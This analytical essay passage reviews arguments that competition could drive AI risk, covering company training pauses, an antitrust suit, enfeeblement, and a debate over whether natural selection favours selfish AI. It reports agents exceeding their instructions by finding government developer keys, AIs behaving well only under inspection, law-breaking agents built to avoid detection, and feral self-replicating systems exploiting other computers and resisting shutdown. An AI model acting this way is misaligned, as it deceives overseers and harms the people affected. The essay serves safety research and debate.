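Two companies have since slowed down without waiting for their rivals. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its latest models, shortly after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, the agents found developer keys for Department of Education data (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI was already under pressure from lawmakers and experts, so fear for its reputation may explain the pause just as well as concern for safety.

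Anthropic's delay is better evidence that values can matter, because no incident forced it. In November the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main purpose was to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. OpenAI's own stoppages that autumn will also have reduced the competitive disadvantage of the delay.

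The delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modelled its effect along with that of a "waiting period", during which a developer may not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. The estimates in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, are medians with wide uncertainty:

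| Measure | Expected delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up while AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months for AI research; about 3.5–5 months for white-collar work |

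The first figure is presumably so low because research continues during the postponement, so the run starts late but with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The figure also doesn't include the benefit Anthropic was aiming for, since six weeks of security work could make theft less likely even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

So the claim that safety values do not stand a chance is too strong. Those values have led companies to accept delays of weeks, which set them back by a real but uncertain amount. But the companies' own policies suggest that they will not sacrifice their competitive position for long, which is nearly all the Overview's argument requires.

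### The lawsuit over slowing down together

If no company can slow down much alone without falling behind, the obvious answer is to slow down together. In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably the same day. Six days later, paying subscribers sued Anthropic and the other three companies under antitrust law, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs say an agreement to slow down deprives customers of the better products that competition would have produced. They do not object if a company slows down by itself or lobbies for regulation.

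A lawsuit does not prove that the companies agreed to anything, and public expressions of support are not a binding deal. But if the plaintiffs are right about the law, companies may not make the agreement that would solve the problem, and each may only act alone, at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei had foreseen this difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies need not wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. His worry that they would use it to stifle competition is reasonable, and it is one reason to prefer rules that a government sets and enforces.

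### From automation to enfeeblement

The second corporate danger is that companies could replace their workers with AI, which could happen even without accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to do more and more work faster and more cheaply than people can. A company that keeps its human workers would then be like a clothing manufacturer that still uses hand looms. Earlier machines took over some tasks and made workers more productive at others, but human-level AI could by definition do everything a person can. It could work around the clock, and many copies could run at once. The result could be mass unemployment, with most people dependent on the owners of AI systems.

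Hendrycks and colleagues foresee what they call enfeeblement, even if governments supported the unemployed. People hand more decisions to AI because it decides better and faster. Events then move too fast for people to follow, as in automated warfare, so they hand over still more. People stop acquiring knowledge and skills because they have little use for them, and eventually nobody could take back control. No company chooses this outcome, though every step towards it may look like an improvement.

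US employment figures do not yet show mass unemployment. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although payrolls shrank by 6,000, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI since May 2023, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is a small number for an economy this large over three and a half years, and some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

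A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). The study attributes the gap to people whom companies never hired, a change less visible than layoffs, and names AI only as a possible cause. If AI is a cause, the missing hires matter more for enfeeblement than the layoffs do. An experienced worker who loses a job still has the skill, at least for a while, but a beginner whom nobody hires may never acquire it. Enfeeblement could also spread while unemployment stays low, if people keep their jobs but merely approve work they no longer understand.

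### Safety regulation

The first remedy Hendrycks and colleagues list is regulation, which would hold every developer to a common standard. If no company may sell a model without certain safeguards, a careful company no longer loses customers by providing them. The authors want independently staffed regulators, and rules that favour companies with high safety standards over those with the best lawyers. The last condition is hard to meet, because a large company can usually afford the paperwork more easily than a small one.

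Some regulation already exists. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Amodei proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with employee-like access to each company, and would limit the speed of development. Under his proposal, states could set stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but adds that liability alone cannot give companies the right incentives. President Trump, however, said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reported.

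A law of this kind would do more to preserve precautions than to stop automation. A company could pass every safety test and still replace its staff, so regulators trying to prevent enfeeblement would have to protect human skill and judgement directly, for instance by requiring qualified people to make certain decisions. A national law would also leave foreign competitors free to continue. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead would allow without an agreement with China.

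## The argument from natural selection and its critics

In their third argument, Hendrycks and colleagues treat the AI systems themselves as the competitors, whereas in the military and corporate arguments people use AI to compete with one another. Armies and companies copy the systems that help them most and drop the rest, so some kinds of AI spread while others disappear. If this continues long enough, they expect the AIs to win the race, rather than any country or company.

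This part of the chapter condenses Hendrycks's paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), published three months earlier. It keeps the main argument but leaves out most of his replies to objections. The chapter's remedies are also mainly policies, whereas the paper has more on the design of AI systems.

### Why selection might favour selfish AI

The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions that together are enough for natural selection. None of them requires genes or living things, and Hendrycks argues that AI meets all three:

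1. Variation: individuals differ. Many developers build AI systems, and customers adapt them to different jobs.
2. Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers base new models on old ones, reuse data and designs, and imitate their rivals.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread more than others. An AI system's fitness, in Hendrycks's usage, is how widely others copy it, imitate it or keep it in use.

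These conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks also applies them to web browsers, where Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome and Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. Since browsers meet the conditions without being considered dangerous, the danger of AI has to come from the kind of traits that spread.

Hendrycks argues that selection tends to favour selfish traits, which help their bearer to spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends this. Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner, and cuckoos trick other birds into raising their chicks. The Overview's AI equivalents include systems so enmeshed in a power grid that people hesitate to switch them off, and systems that plead not to be turned off. Hendrycks and colleagues also count any AI that does a job well enough to put people out of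 work, a standard that the power loom would also meet. This usage is legitimate, but it is so broad that evidence of one selfish trait, such as replacing workers, is not evidence of another, such as deceiving owners.

In the most useful example in both works, a careful company instructs its agents never to break the law, and a less careful one tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents can do everything the first's can, and they can also commit crimes that are profitable and hard to detect. Hendrycks therefore expects them to do better on average, and expects other companies to copy them.

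Natural selection also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doesn't expect this to protect people. Animals return favours, but only while the other party has something to offer. He thinks that once AIs are far more capable than humans, they will have as little reason to trade with people as people have to trade with ravens. Animals also help their relatives. A gene for doing so can spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds what the helper loses. (Hendrycks states this inequality the wrong way round, but the mistake doesn't affect his conclusion.) AIs are not related to people, and would have much more in common with one another. Groups that cooperate can outcompete groups that don't, but a group of AIs gains from including people only if those people contribute something.

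Very intelligent AIs might also become moral by reasoning about ethics. Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs choose to act on them. He thinks it would be foolish to bet on all three.

These replies mostly concern a world in which AIs no longer need people. They are good reasons not to count on kindness in such a world, but they do not show how AIs would escape human control. That depends on what happens while people still choose which systems to copy.

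### Lax and strict agents in numbers

A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers that do not come from Hendrycks, shows what the argument requires. Suppose 1 percent of agents are lax, the rest are strict, and lax agents spread 5 percent faster in each generation, meaning each round of copying and replacement. The ratio of lax to strict agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 per generation. The two kinds become equally common after about 94 generations, the solution to 1.05ⁿ = 99. The lax share rises only from 1 to 1.05 percent in the first generation, but by more than a percentage point per generation when it is near 50 percent.

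If people detect and remove a fraction *d* of the lax agents in every generation, the growth factor becomes 1.05 × (1 − *d*), which is less than 1 when *d* is more than about 4.8 percent.

| Lax agents removed per generation | Growth factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | Half the population after about 94 generations |
| 2 percent | 1.029 | Half the population after about 161 generations |
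| 4.8 percent | About 1 | Stay at about 1 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.945 | Down to 0.1 percent after about 41 generations |

Lax agents can take over with only a modest but steady advantage, but detecting them at a modest, steady rate is enough to stop them. The dispute is therefore about who selects the agents and what those selectors can detect.

The time available to notice a problem depends on who makes the copies. If a generation is a new model release every four months, 94 generations take about 31 years, which is plenty of time. If agents copied themselves every hour, the same change would take about four days.

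Detection may also get harder as selection proceeds. If inspectors catch 10 percent of clumsy lax agents in each generation but only 2 percent of lax agents that behave well under inspection, the clumsy ones die out and the others spread. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen, which installed software that changed how its engines ran during emissions tests, so that the tests selected for cars that could pass them, whether or not they were clean on the road.

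### Who does the selecting

Hendrycks makes his argument in words, without a formal model. The economist Tyler Cowen objected to this in April 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* Evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and Cowen wondered why someone who put the probability of doom above 80 percent had not built one. He wanted a model to reflect that people will copy and recommend AIs that please them, and that many people don't want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to reflect that people can give AIs incentives, as employers do with staff, and stop investing in systems that shirk.

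Both points challenge the 5 percent advantage in the illustration. If customers dislike lax agents, or owners have to pay for the crimes their agents commit, lax agents may spread more slowly than strict ones and die out even without inspections. But Cowen makes these claims only about the early stages, and Hendrycks and colleagues agree that people would at first select cooperative AIs. They expect the trouble to come later, when AIs run most processes and deal mainly with one another.

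Boudry and Friederich, in their *Philosophical Studies* paper, question whether that stage would follow from market competition. They compare AI with domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. Dogs satisfy Lewontin's conditions just as wolves do, but breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are meek and obedient as a result. AI systems are in a similar position, since people decided what to develop and release after GPT-4, which did not produce its successor by making slightly altered copies of itself.

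On this view, Hendrycks shifts between two senses of natural selection. He shows that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, which also cover dog breeding. He then predicts selfishness from what happens under blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. Hendrycks anticipates this objection in an appendix where, Boudry and Friederich report, he sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection as having little theoretical importance in biology. They agree that the distinction does not affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but argue that it matters a great deal for predicting traits.

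They are right about this, and the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the formal basis for his argument, supports them. The equation gives the change in a trait's average value as the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness, plus a term for changes that arise in transmission. It holds whether a breeder, a market or a predator causes the differences in fitness, so it cannot show that selfishness will be among the traits that spread.

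Hendrycks and his co-authors give a better answer in the Overview, where they argue that people have only nominal influence over selection because competition forces companies to choose the most competitive systems. If unselfish AI performs worse, some companies will choose the selfish kind. The dispute is then an empirical one about what buyers, courts and regulators reward, and aviation's record shows that they can reward safety.

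Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that developers usually put performance first. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Developers later turned to deep learning, which produces more capable systems that even their makers don't fully understand. So developers will give up transparency for performance, but they may not give up obedience, because a disobedient product is usually worse for its buyer. The lax agent is dangerous because it can serve its owner well while harming somebody else.

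This is also why domestication does not guarantee safety, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select the most lethal AI while keeping full control over which systems it copies.

### Deception and going feral

An intelligent agent might work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent with a selfish motive for pretending must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. The objection is fair, but Hendrycks's argument does not need deception to explain the origin of selfishness. In the illustration, the first 1 percent of lax agents exist because a careless company built them, and deception only has to help them survive inspection.

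Boudry and Friederich raise a further objection that is harder to answer. For the process to count as Darwinian, AI systems would have to grow slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers ever managing to select against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. They accept that a single deceptive system could still cause a catastrophe, but natural selection would not be the cause.

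They agree with Hendrycks that feral AIs, meaning ones that reproduce outside human control, could well evolve to resist being switched off if they varied and competed for computing power or money. Some experimental evidence supports this. In Tierra, a program in which simple digital organisms copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, parasites evolved although nobody had selected for them. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* cites Tierra as an example of blind digital evolution, safely confined to a sandbox.

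Boudry and Friederich add that very advanced AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. This weakens the prediction that such AIs would be selfish in the way animals are. But the AIs would then be choosing their successors' goals, and those goals might still leave no place for humans.

### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a new version of the argument in the journal PNAS. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but Müller and his co-authors think breeding can also lead to a loss of control.

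Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for large ears, and neither trait made the organism harder to manage. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control other species. Each improvement could therefore narrow the gap in ability between developers and their systems. Control would also have to be close to perfect, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. An AI would not have to be cleverer than people to be dangerous. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the mammals it infects even though it has no intelligence.

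Boudry answers that greater capability does not automatically give a system a drive to escape. Chess programs have long been far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The example shows that a system can gain ability without gaining such a drive, but a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An agent that writes software, spends money and supervises other agents has many more ways to evade control, and its actions are harder for its owner to check.

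The two sides also disagree about what happens after a model is released. Müller and his co-authors point out that anyone can copy and modify models whose weights are public. Even if a developer selects for docility, later users may select for attention-grabbing content or the ability to get past filters. Boudry replies that these users are still breeders, only more numerous, and that medieval farmers also produced their crops without central control. Because people want different things, he expects many kinds of AI, with no general drift towards selfishness.

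He is right that this selection is not blind, but a careful developer cannot remove lax agents that someone else is copying. In the illustration, *d* is the removal rate for the whole population, so one company's diligence may barely change it.

Boudry condensed his case into a commentary for PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July with *Reply to Boudry*. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. They also argue that breeders will increasingly have to judge AI by its outward behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Finally, they cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly prompted to, or made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge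 that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but say that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

Feral evolution requires more than replication. The copies would also have to vary in ways that later copies inherit, find computing power that nobody shuts off, and keep replicating for many generations. Experiments that show a system copying itself don't show how close AI is to meeting these other conditions. In a related criticism, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) accepts that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is useful, but argues that regulators need measurable thresholds to know when an AI system has become evolvable enough to require controls.

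Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that precaution has its own downsides. He thinks that opposition to nuclear energy led to tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution. He also notes that for thousands of years breeders could judge animals only by their outward behaviour. But no dog could recognise a test and behave differently afterwards, as Hendrycks worries an AI might.

Boudry thinks even feral AI would not mean the end of the world. Computer viruses and the people who fight them have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. These precedents are encouraging, but neither computer viruses nor parasites can plan. Boudry himself notes that early humans, who could plan, helped drive several large animals to extinction.

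### Selection and imitation among language models

Boudry also denies that today's language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth's false markings help its genes to spread, but he thinks a released model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This claim is doubtful when people choose models for their ability to persuade. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) created that kind of selection on a small scale.

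They took two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had them write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model played an audience of 20 different people, who compared two messages at a time and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winners. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate model checked the new messages for harmful content, with these results for that version:

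| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

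Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The simulated audience chose the messages it liked, and dishonesty increased even though nobody selected for it. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's 56 percent of the time.

But most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and dishonesty and success did not always rise together. Qwen's pitches became more misleading yet won only 50.5 percent of contests against the untrained model. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation.

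The experiment supports Hendrycks on one important point, that someone who selects for success can get harmful traits without wanting them. It does not show a drive for self-preservation or any resistance to human control. The researchers could measure the harmful traits, so a developer who cared about them could select against them. It is less clear whether a seller would, since the customer bears much of the harm.

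Undesirable behaviour could also spread without further training. Hendrycks counts imitation as a way for traits to pass between AIs, so an agent that saw a teammate get away with cheating might begin to cheat too.

This possibility complicates Boudry and Friederich's argument that natural selection weakens when traits move freely between lineages. That may be so, but free movement could spread a bad trait much faster than selection would. Suppose the lax agents in the illustration have no other advantage, but each one leads one strict agent to imitate it in every generation. The lax share then doubles each generation and passes half in the sixth.

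Imitation differs from selection, however, because an agent can learn to cheat from a teammate without outcompeting honest agents or leaving more copies of itself. Cheating on a task is selfish in Hendrycks's sense only if it helps the agent spread, as it would if owners kept and copied the agents that produced inflated results.

### Keeping control of reproduction

Hendrycks proposes using several safeguards together because he expects each to have flaws. Developers could give AI systems an artificial conscience, an internal mechanism that stops them from doing harm, and inspect their inner workings instead of relying on behaviour alone. Cooperative AIs could also work together to restrain those that exploit others. In the illustration, restraint by other AIs and inspection raise the removal rate, while a conscience in every system leaves fewer lax agents to remove. Developers still have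 to accept any loss of performance, which is why Hendrycks also discusses regulation.

Müller and his co-authors want AI reproduction to remain under complete, centralised human control. Boudry thinks the danger is much further off, but he also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. If some escape anyway, he expects that people will need docile AIs to hunt them down.
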